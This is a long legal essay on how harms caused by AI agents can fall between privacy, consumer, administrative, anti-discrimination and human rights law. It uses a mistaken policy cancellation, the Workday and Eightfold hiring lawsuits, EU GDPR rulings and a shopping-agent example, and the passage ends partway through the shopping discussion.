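# Harms that fall between overlapping laws when AI agents act

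## The five bodies of law and how a harm can fall between them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, without a person approving each step. For example, an agent can log in to an insurer's website and change a home insurance policy, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about it. When an agent harms someone, up to five bodies of law may apply. These are privacy, consumer, administrative, anti-discrimination and human rights law, and each has its own duties, remedies and enforcers. Legislators often left a matter out of one body of law because they expected another to deal with it. This can leave a gap, which is a harm that more than one body of law bears on but for which none gives the victim or a regulator a usable remedy.

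The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan, use outside tools, run intermediate steps without approval, change something in the world (by sending an email or making a payment, for example) and adjust the plan in light of the results. Tool use is the main difference between an agent and a language model that only writes text. It also determines which laws matter. Under the AI Act, an agent that answers customers must disclose that it is a machine, while much the same software used to rank job applications is a "high-risk" system with a long list of further duties.

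In the older, common-law sense, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, with the principal's assent and under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position by doing so. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) warn against applying agency law directly to software, which does not respond to penalties and incentives as a human agent does. They prefer to use it as a list of harms for engineers to design against. A victim cannot sue the software, so any claim has to reach either the developer, the company that built the model or agent, or the deployer, the company, authority or person that put it to use.

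### The five regimes

The main privacy law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It binds the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it applies as soon as someone reads, stores or sends such data by computer. A victim must show a breach of a GDPR duty, such as the duty to keep data accurate or secure. Article 22 also restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. National data protection authorities can impose fines, and individuals can sue for both financial loss and distress. The United States has no general federal counterpart.

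Consumer law binds traders, meaning people or companies that deal with consumers for business purposes. It usually applies to misleading advertising, hidden charges and aggressive selling. The harm is mostly economic, in that the consumer buys something they would not otherwise have bought. National authorities and consumer associations enforce the EU rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal statute against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Consumers cannot sue under that statute, but they often can under state laws. Under Australian consumer law, people who lose money through misleading conduct in trade can sue.

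Administrative law binds public authorities when they make a decision or fail to make one the law requires. It covers defects such as an unfair procedure, reliance on an irrelevant consideration or a lack of legal power. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen enforce it. The standard remedy is to set the decision aside and have the authority decide again, and awards of money are less common.

Anti-discrimination law binds employers, landlords, shops, schools and others in the fields each statute lists. It covers worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It also covers disparate impact, which Europeans call indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Victims can bring claims, and specialised bodies such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate or sue.

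Finally, human rights law binds states. The European Convention on Human Rights covers interference by public bodies and, in some cases, a state's failure to protect people from one another. A victim can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only against a state, and only after trying the national courts. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Australia has no national bill of rights, though some of its states and territories have their own.

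### Four questions and a cancelled policy

Under each of the five regimes, a victim has a remedy only if the rule binds someone involved, a triggering act occurred, the law recognises the harm, and someone can enforce the rule. All four conditions must be met under the same regime, so a victim may have no claim even if each condition is met somewhere among the five. For example, a victim cannot build a case by combining a party bound under consumer law with a harm recognised under privacy law.

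Suppose a tenant in an EU country rents a flat through a private letting agency, and her lease allows the agency to manage her home contents policy. The agency uses an AI agent to tidy its accounts. Although all the records it used were correct, the agent wrongly inferred that her policy duplicated the landlord's building insurance and emailed the insurer to cancel it. A month later, a pipe bursts and ruins €6,000 worth of her belongings, and the insurer pays nothing.

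| Regime | Bound party? | Triggering act? | Recognised harm? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes, the agency is the controller | Processing, yes; a breach, arguable | Yes, financial loss | Yes, by regulator or court |
| Consumer | Yes, the agency is a trader | Doubtful: she made no purchasing decision | Possibly | Yes, if there was a breach |
| Administrative | No, the agency is private | – | – | – |
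| Anti-discrimination | Yes, it provides housing | No link to a protected characteristic | – | – |
| Human rights | No, the duties fall on the state | – | – | – |

Privacy law gives her the best chance. An automated system ended one of her contracts without anyone reviewing the decision, so she could invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency would reply that the GDPR makes an exception for decisions necessary for a contract, and that managing the policy was part of its contract with her. They would then argue over whether the agency had put the required safeguards in place. Her consumer claim is weaker because EU rules on unfair commercial practices cover conduct likely to distort a consumer's decision, and she made no decision. Her lawyer could still argue that the agency's silence kept her from buying new cover. Apart from the five regimes, the ordinary law of contract and negligence might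 well get her money back, depending on the lease.

So the tenant has probably not fallen into a gap, but small changes to the facts would change the answers a lot. If a city housing office had run the agent, administrative and human rights law would both bind the office, yet setting aside the cancellation after the flood might not pay for the furniture. If the agent had made this error more often for tenants with foreign-sounding names, there would be a case for disparate impact. In the United States, her privacy claim would be much narrower. If she had run the agent herself, there would be no letting agency to blame, only the developer and her own instructions.

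### How one law relies on another

The bluntest drafting technique is the carve-out, a clause that removes a matter from one law because legislators believe another law covers it. When Australia's parliament extended the Privacy Act to private companies in 2000, it exempted what employers do with employee records in connection with the employment. The Attorney-General at the time agreed that these records deserved protection but called this "more properly a matter for workplace relations legislation". In 2008, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the government on changes to the law, found that workplace law still did not protect the records sufficiently.

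The ALRC's *Arguments for removing the exemption* sets out what people on each side told the commission. The privacy regulator of New South Wales described private-sector employees as being in "an information privacy void", and the federal privacy office had turned away a significant number of complaints because of the exemption. Employers' groups answered that laws on workplace relations, discrimination, safety, unfair dismissal and contract already protected workers. A government department saw no "significant detriment" that would justify the cost of change. The employers were right that many laws were relevant, but that is a weak answer to the complaint. Unfair dismissal law, for example, does little for a worker who still has her job but whose psychiatric history has been shared around the office.

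The exemption was still in force in March 2023, when law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *Australian Privacy Act Review Report key takeaways for employers* (2023) listed three options then under consideration: abolish it, modify it, or keep it and strengthen privacy through workplace legislation, as was planned in 2000.

A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act's *Article 2* is more careful than the Australian exemption. It allows the European Commission to limit some duties for high-risk AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety legislation already covers. The Commission may do so only where that legislation gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. According to the amending regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, the aim is to reduce duplication and paperwork. The Australian exemption had no such condition and took effect whether or not workplace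 law ever came to fill the gap. The effectiveness of the European condition will depend on how strictly the Commission compares the two sets of rules, which it has until August 2027 to do.

A without-prejudice clause provides that one law leaves another law's rules untouched. Article 2(7) of the EU AI Act does this for data protection law, apart from two articles on particular uses of personal data, and Article 2(9) does it for consumer protection and product safety. The Act's preamble extends the principle to existing EU law generally, including fundamental rights. Under these clauses, a company cannot use compliance with the AI Act as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, but any gap in the GDPR remains.

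That matters because the AI Act offers victims little. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that the Act delegates much of the regulatory work to AI providers without adequate oversight or effective ways to obtain redress. AI laws elsewhere don't make up for this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six sets of AI rules by how far they reach each layer of an AI system, from 0 for no provision to 3 for a specific, enforceable duty. Training data and the model each averaged 2.3, while output averaged 1.7. Averages of rankings like these are rough, and a rule that reaches a layer doesn't necessarily provide a remedy, but the rules cover how companies build a system more than what it produces.

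Two other techniques for limiting a statute's scope are easier to miss. A statute can exclude a type of damage, as EU product liability law does with purely financial loss, or it can bind only people in a particular role. Consumer law binds only traders, so it doesn't cover a private person who sells a used bicycle through an AI agent. Employment rules bind only employers, and the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to individuals who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. Statutes also combine techniques. The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative designs, but only on online platforms and only where consumer or data protection law doesn't already cover the practice.

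### Why the gaps persist

Regulators often leave such gaps unfilled. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the American legal scholar William Buzbee explained why by comparing regulation to a shared pasture, which herders ruin because each gains from adding an animal while all of them bear the damage. He had problems such as urban sprawl in mind. Where many authorities could act and none has the main responsibility, the first to act pays for the investigation and the lawsuits and makes enemies, while the others pay nothing and can each expect someone else to step in. Voters also cannot tell which authority to blame.

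Jacob Gersen, another American legal scholar, studied the same problem by looking at how legislatures assign power, first in a 2006 article on overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) describes two choices a legislature makes. It can give authority to one agency or to several, and it can cover the whole of a field or only part of it. Overlap occurs when two agencies have power over the same matter, and underlap when neither does. The two are related because vague wording that leaves people unsure whether both agencies may act often leaves them equally unsure whether either may.

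Overlapping laws can back each other up, as seat belts and airbags do. If one fails, the other may hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single regulator misses 30% of harmful cases. Two such regulators whose errors are independent would both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But officials, unlike airbags, react to having a backup. If each relaxes because the other is there and now misses 60%, with errors still independent, 36% of cases escape them both, which is worse than one regulator working alone. Two regulators do worse than one when each misses more than about 55%, the square root of 0.3.

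Whether people relax in this way depends on their incentives. Gersen describes a formal model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication helps when agencies' aims are very different from the legislature's, but backfires when their aims are close, because the agencies free-ride on each other. Overlap can also make it harder for an industry to win over its regulators, since there are several of them. Gersen also suggests that a legislature might leave boundaries vague on purpose, so that agencies build up expertise in order to claim jurisdiction.

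Some agencies instead disclaim authority. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted, in a case that reached the Supreme Court, that it had no power over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had none over tobacco before reversing itself. Both examples support the part of Buzbee's theory that involves agencies declining power, but they do not establish that each agency did so because it was waiting for another regulator, as he proposes. Gersen suggests a different motive, that agencies may value autonomy more than jurisdiction.

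A more mundane explanation is that many legislators seem not to have thought about the neighbouring statute at all. Australia's Attorney-General did, and named the law he was relying on. But *Duplicative Delegations*, a study of how US statutes come to give several agencies the same authority, finds that the duplication is pervasive and mostly either unintentional or incidental to something else the legislature wanted.

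This theory developed around agencies of a single government, and it applies only partly to the five regimes. A regulator can wait for another regulator to take up a problem, but a court has to decide the case in front of it. Somebody has to bring that case, though, and a tenant who has lost €6,000 may also hope that a regulator will act first.

### Problems that resemble a gap

Sometimes a victim gets no remedy because nobody uses a good rule that already exists. That problem needs a different solution from a gap in the law. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) judges India's consumer statute broadly adequate for AI systems that deal with consumers, with some gaps, yet reports no AI-related consumer cases in the courts. The paper tentatively attributes this to enforcement bodies' lack of technical capacity and consumers' lack of awareness. Training and publicity would help there more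 than another statute.

European discrimination law is under-enforced and also has a hole in its coverage. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, argued that anti-discrimination and data protection law could do much against illegal discrimination by AI if authorities enforced them effectively. But he also described unfair treatment that better enforcement would not reach. An AI system can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic, and most anti-discrimination statutes then do not apply, however unfair the result. This hole in anti-discrimination law becomes a gap if no other regime offers a remedy.

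A harm can also fall between laws because it is uncertain how they apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a design choice and because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that run with less supervision add to the uncertainty. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. The tenant's Article 22 claim is an example of this uncertainty. She may win, and a judgment or a regulator's guideline would settle the question without new legislation.

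*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes damage that emerges from many individually reasonable actions by different agents, with no decisive contributor for the victim to pursue. In such cases, the first of the four questions may have no answer, even if a court rules clearly on what the law means.

A gap is hardest to distinguish from a deliberate choice not to regulate. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an outline of the AI Act, most AI systems pose minimal risk and carry no additional legal obligations. Legislators considered these systems and decided against more rules, and a critic may disagree with that decision without having found an oversight. Those systems remain subject to existing legislation, however, so the effect of the choice depends on what the other laws contain. Legislators' statements from the time are the best guide to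 whether an omission was deliberate. Australia's government said that employee records deserved protection but left them without enough of it, which makes that exemption a failed handover rather than a decision to let employees bear the loss. Where an overlap or omission was accidental, there may be no such statement, and calling the result a gap is a judgment about what the law ought to cover.

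## A hiring agent screens out applicants

Employers have long used software to sort job applications, and newer products take over more of the process. An AI hiring agent might read the applications, rank them, discard the lowest-ranked and send the rejection emails before a recruiter has opened any CVs. If it turns down older people more often than younger ones, the applicants are unlikely to notice, because each sees only their own rejection.

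The leading lawsuit about such screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Workday is a California company that sells human resources software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023. He says employers using its software had rejected him more than 100 times. Three more applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs. So far the judges have ruled on whom the applicants can sue, who may join them and what evidence they can get, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

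The dispute concerns three features. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. These are closer to scoring tools than to AI agents, which would carry out the whole process themselves. The rulings still matter for agents because the judge's reasoning depends on which task the employer hands over, regardless of the technology that performs it.

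### Suing the company that sells the software

The US statutes against employment discrimination bind employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither, only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another. She reasoned that if employers give Workday the job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews, Workday can be liable for how it does that job.

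Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In a 1982 case, an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable as the employer's agent for calculating pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. So if the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Lin wrote, "This is the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address." The gap is within one body of law, and in her view Congress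 had already filled it with the word "agent".

Not every software company becomes an agent in this sense. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the maker of the email program that delivers the rejections. Workday was different because, on Mobley's account, its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. One employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person was involved.

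The developer of a general-purpose AI agent is harder to classify than Workday. Suppose a firm gives such an agent access to its inbox and tells it to turn down unsuitable applicants for a warehouse job. The agent takes part in the choice at least as much as Workday's tools allegedly do, but its developer never offered to screen applicants and may not know that anyone uses the product that way. Lin's focus on the delegated function helps the applicant, though it isn't obvious that the firm has delegated anything to the developer. If the firm has only twelve employees, the federal statutes don't cover it, because they apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age claims.

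In the same ruling, Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. That left his disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent. Lin also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and had not shown that Workday looked for candidates. An AI agent that searches for people to fill a post might well count as an employment agency.

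### Who may join the suit

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test at this early stage as a low bar. Applicants had to identify one common policy, and Lin found it in the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) stressed that she found a common policy even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used the AI features differently.

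The distinction behind the spreadsheet comparison reappears in the definition of the collective. According to Strydom, the collective covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI because the employer had switched those features on. It excludes anyone an employer screened out using only its own criteria.

But applicants cannot know which features an employer had switched on. The plaintiffs proposed letting people pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would unfairly harm its customers. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that Workday instead had to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled the AI features, and the administrator would check whether each person qualified.

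More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of members there was no evidence that its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That may be true, but a lack of evidence is also to be expected when the people affected cannot see the process.

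The age claim has a weakness that the race and sex claims do not. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex discrimination, expressly protects "applicants for employment" from practices with a disparate impact. Congress added those words in 1972 but never added them to the corresponding clause of the age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts, in cases that Workday cited, have therefore held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims about age. Their rulings don't bind courts in California, and Lin disagreed with them in 2024 and again in March 2026. Bussing, an employment lawyer, argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Workday's position is unconvincing because it would leave nobody able to challenge biased hiring policies. The position is stronger than she allows, since two full appeals courts have accepted it. If a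 higher court sided with them, older applicants could no longer bring disparate impact claims about age, though women and Black applicants could still bring theirs about sex and race.

State law may make up for some of this. In June 2026 Lin let the applicants bring claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, a law-firm summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, adds that Workday's liability under the state law does not depend on that of its customers. In 2024 Lin had dismissed a different California claim, that Workday had aided employers' discrimination, because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated, which the new claim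 does not require.

Workday objected that the state law shouldn't cover applicants in other places. At the hearing, Lin called this position "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every state and of other countries instead (Eslinger, 2026, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

### The vendor has the algorithm, the employers have the data

After these rulings, the law plausibly applies to Workday, a rejection can trigger it, and a lost chance at a job counts as a harm under it. To prove disparate impact, the applicants still have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity between groups. For that they need records of many applicants, and preferably the results of any tests for bias.

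They asked Workday for both. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused both requests. Workday's lawyers had directed its bias testing of Candidate Skills Match, and Workday told the court that the purpose was to get legal advice. The resulting privilege covers the underlying data and the testing code as well as the results, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. The applicants argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that mentioning the tests was not enough, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The paper advises companies to have lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays confidential. If companies follow that advice, outsiders will see even less of their testing.

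Beeler also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, the customers own the data. Lin then sent back the narrower question of whether Workday nevertheless possesses the data, since they are stored on its servers. In July, Beeler found that it does not. Strydom reports that the customers keep the data in separate, password-protected accounts, and that Workday's contracts forbid it from accessing them freely.

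| Evidence | Vendor | Employer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| The vendor's bias tests | Yes, but privileged | No | No |
| Records of all applicants | On its servers, outside its legal control | Yes, for its own jobs | Own applications only |
| Which features were on, and the criteria set | Knows who enabled them | Yes | No |

The applicants can ask the court to order employers to hand over records, but they would have to approach hundreds of companies. Some companies that received such demands told the applicants to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

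Part of the difficulty was avoidable. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (January 2026), Lin pointed out that the applicants' lawyers had held a customer list since October 2025 but had not sent a demand to any employer. They had also left whole volumes of Workday's documents unread for months. She said the case might involve hundreds of millions of people and questioned whether these lawyers could represent them adequately.

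Beeler did order Workday, which uses the same tools to hire its own staff, to give the applicants the workforce demographics reports it files with the federal government. These may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover only one of its thousands of users, Workday itself.

### Why one employer's records are not enough

Suppose 50 employers use the same screening tool, and each receives applications from 20 people under 40 and 20 people over 40. At each employer, 9 of the younger applicants pass (45%) and 6 of the older ones (30%). The older group's pass rate divided by the younger group's is 0.67. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic origin and expressly exclude age, but the ratio is a convenient measure for age too.

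But with only 40 applicants, a difference of three people could easily be luck. To check, a statistician divides the difference in pass rates by its standard error, the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. Of the 40 applicants, 15 pass, or 37.5%, so the standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/20 + 1/20)), or about 0.153. Dividing the observed difference of 0.15 by this gives a z-score of about 1, below the roughly 2 that courts usually look for.

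If someone pools the records of all 50 employers, the pass rates are still 45% and 30%, but each group now has 1,000 people. The standard error falls to about 0.022 and z rises to about 7, which chance would almost never produce. Pooling the records of just five employers would give a z of about 2.2. So each employer could examine its own records honestly and find nothing conclusive, even though the combined records show a strong pattern.

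Pooling can also make it look as though employers treat older applicants differently when they don't. Suppose one employer passes 80% of all applicants and another passes 20%, and neither treats older people differently. If 80 younger and 20 older people apply to the first, and 20 younger and 80 older people apply to the second, then 68 of the 100 younger applicants pass but only 32 of the 100 older ones. The ratio is 0.47, and all of the difference comes from where people applied. Statisticians avoid this by comparing older and younger applicants within each employer and then combining the results, so they need to know which employer each record came from. They also have to allow for people who apply many times, because applications from the same person are not independent evidence.

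Workday relies on such differences to argue against a class action. It says that two separate companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to set them up. Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's argument that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. If the data did lack ages, the applicants cannot do even the simple calculation above for the claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. Testing for disparities by race or disability needs still more sensitive data, a problem that also affects personalised pricing.

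A less persuasive argument from Workday is that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end that way anyway. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) relays figures that the applicants attribute to a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. With so few offers, comparing rejections and silence would miss all but a very large effect. Pass rates at the screening stage would be far more informative.

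The same figures are relevant to Mobley's own story, which Lin found compelling. At that average rate, 100 independent applications would all fail by chance only about once in 2,700 times. Mobley's applications weren't independent, though, as he was presumably sending much the same CV each time. His rejections alone can't show whether a hundred recruiters all disliked it for a good reason or a single scoring tool marked it down a hundred times for a bad one.

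Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether the age collective should continue. If she rules against the applicants on both, they could still sue one by one, but each would face the small-numbers problem.

### The federal government steps back

A regulator could pool the records more easily than a group of applicants could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can demand documents from employers, and it backed Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Under the order, federal agencies must give low priority to disparate impact cases, including employment cases under Title VII. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only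 on disparate impact.

Applicants can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it for age discrimination in 2005, at least for existing employees. But applicants no longer have the public investigator and must rely on the courts' rules about evidence, under which the *Mobley* applicants have struggled. Under the same order, the Attorney General is to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, which could eventually threaten the California claims.

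Local rules help a little. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and to publish the pass rates by sex and race. Published results cannot be privileged, so the rule avoids the obstacle in *Mobley*, but it doesn't require figures on age.

### Treating the score as a credit report

Another lawsuit against a hiring-software company relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute from 1970, and a similar California law, rather than on discrimination law. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026. Their complaint alleges that the company gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and rates their likely success in the job from 0 to 5. Kistler and Bhaumik say they never saw these ratings and had no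 chance to correct mistakes.

The federal statute covers much more than loans. A "consumer report" includes information about someone's character, reputation or "personal characteristics" that a reporting agency supplies for use in hiring. Before an employer turns someone down because of such a report, it must give the person a copy and a summary of their rights. The agency must let people see their files and must investigate anything they dispute. For a wilful violation, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. If the statute applies, an agent that rejects people within an hour of receiving their applications would almost certainly break it.

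Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies depends mainly on whether Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The word "evaluates" helps the applicants. Eightfold denies gathering data in the way they describe and says it works with what candidates share or its customers provide. A company that only processes an employer's own files resembles the employer's staff more than a credit bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the act, said in a 2024 circular that the act could cover algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025. Courts can still reach the same conclusion from the act itself.

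A win for Kistler would let applicants see their own ratings, which Mobley can't do. They still wouldn't see other people's ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the software treats older applicants worse. The right to correct mistakes wouldn't help with that either, because a report can be accurate in every detail and still lead to a biased score.

### The European Union treats the score as a decision

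In the EU, an applicant's best starting point is privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Companies may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the company relies on contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Public employers must also follow separate rules on automated decisions by the state.

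In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling addresses an objection that a software vendor could raise, that it only produces a score and the employer makes the decision. In the case, a German credit agency, SCHUFA, had given a woman a score, and a bank then refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and it gave her only an outline, citing trade secrecy.

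The Court's main reason was that any other reading would leave "a lacuna in legal protection". If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have owed her one, but banks usually could not explain the score because they did not know how it worked. Lin reasoned similarly about Workday seven months later. Both she and the European judges read an existing legal term broadly, "agent" in her case and "decision" in theirs, so that the law would cover the company that did the assessment.

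SCHUFA was a controller because it decided for itself why and how to produce its scores. Hiring vendors, however, commonly process applicants' data on an employer's instructions, in which case the employer is the controller and owes the applicant an explanation. The employer can't excuse itself by saying that it doesn't understand the software, because the GDPR requires its contract to oblige the vendor to help with such requests. This puts applicants in a better position than in the US, where the employers and Workday could each refer them to the other.

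Human involvement is the harder issue. If a recruiter reads every CV and uses the score as one factor among several, Article 22 probably does not apply. If she rejects everyone the software marks "low", it probably does. Applicants can't tell which of these happened, and an employer has a reason to overstate the recruiter's role.

In February 2025, the Court set out what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how they had led to the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. If the company believes that an answer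 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interests against the company's and decides how much she may see.

From such an explanation, a rejected applicant might learn that a four-year career break had cost her the interview, but not that the software passes older applicants at two-thirds the rate of younger ones, because the right covers only her own data. She needs anti-discrimination law for that, but it gives her no right to the employer's statistics. In 2012, in a case brought by a rejected engineer, Galina Meister, the Court of Justice held that an applicant who appears to meet the requirements has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else. However, a national court may count an employer's complete refusal to give information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. Once there are enough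 such facts, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. American applicants get no such shift in the burden of proof, but they can demand far more documents.

So an applicant in Europe can get an explanation but not the comparison between groups, while an applicant in the United States may get only the comparison, after years of litigation. Neither piece of evidence alone is enough to be sure of winning.

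### When the AI Act's hiring rules start

The EU AI Act could bring the evidence together. Because hiring systems count as high-risk, their developers will have to check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Employers will have to assign someone to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documentation when their work requires it. The Act also gives applicants a right to have the employer explain what part the system played in a decision, unless another EU law already does.

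These duties on developers and employers were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment to the Act moved the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment.

The delay will last longer for some products. A system on the market before the new date does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. That may happen soon for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, but an employer could keep using an older scoring tool for years.

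## A shopping agent buys for a consumer

A shopping agent works for the consumer, whereas the software in the hiring cases worked for the companies that rejected applicants. The consumer gives the agent an instruction, a budget and a way to pay, and it can then choose a product and order it without asking her again. If the purchase goes wrong, she may have to rely on rules written for people who read web pages and click buttons, although she did neither.

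Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, argued in *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (2025) that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision. He then examined the consequences rule by rule in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE. CERRE has corporate members, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the series support or input, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content. Busch still makes points they would not welcome, such as his warning that uniform rules could be too lenient on agents built into a device's operating system, which Apple and Microsoft are well placed to offer.

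Suppose a woman in Austria tells her agent to buy a pushchair that costs at most €300, folds small enough for a luggage rack, and arrives by Friday.

### From the instruction to the order

Few consumer rules apply when a consumer instructs her shopping agent. Busch suggests that the law should focus more on this moment, because she may make no later decision. She does have a contract with the company that provides the agent. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, the agent must do what the provider promised and what users can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, she can demand a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract. But a discount on a €20 subscription does little to make up for a pushchair that doesn't fold, and the directive leaves damages to national law.

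The agent then searches the shops. EU law requires an online seller to give a long list of information before an order, including the price, the main features and the seller's identity. Critics often say these lists overwhelm people. An agent can read all of it and pick out what matters to this buyer, which Busch counts as a benefit. Much of the information also protects her even if nobody reads it, because the Consumer Rights Directive makes it part of the contract. If the product page gives a folded width of 50 cm, the seller owes her a pushchair that folds to 50 cm. Warnings, however, only work if someone notices them. If the agent doesn't mention that a free trial becomes a paid subscription, she may not find out until she is charged.

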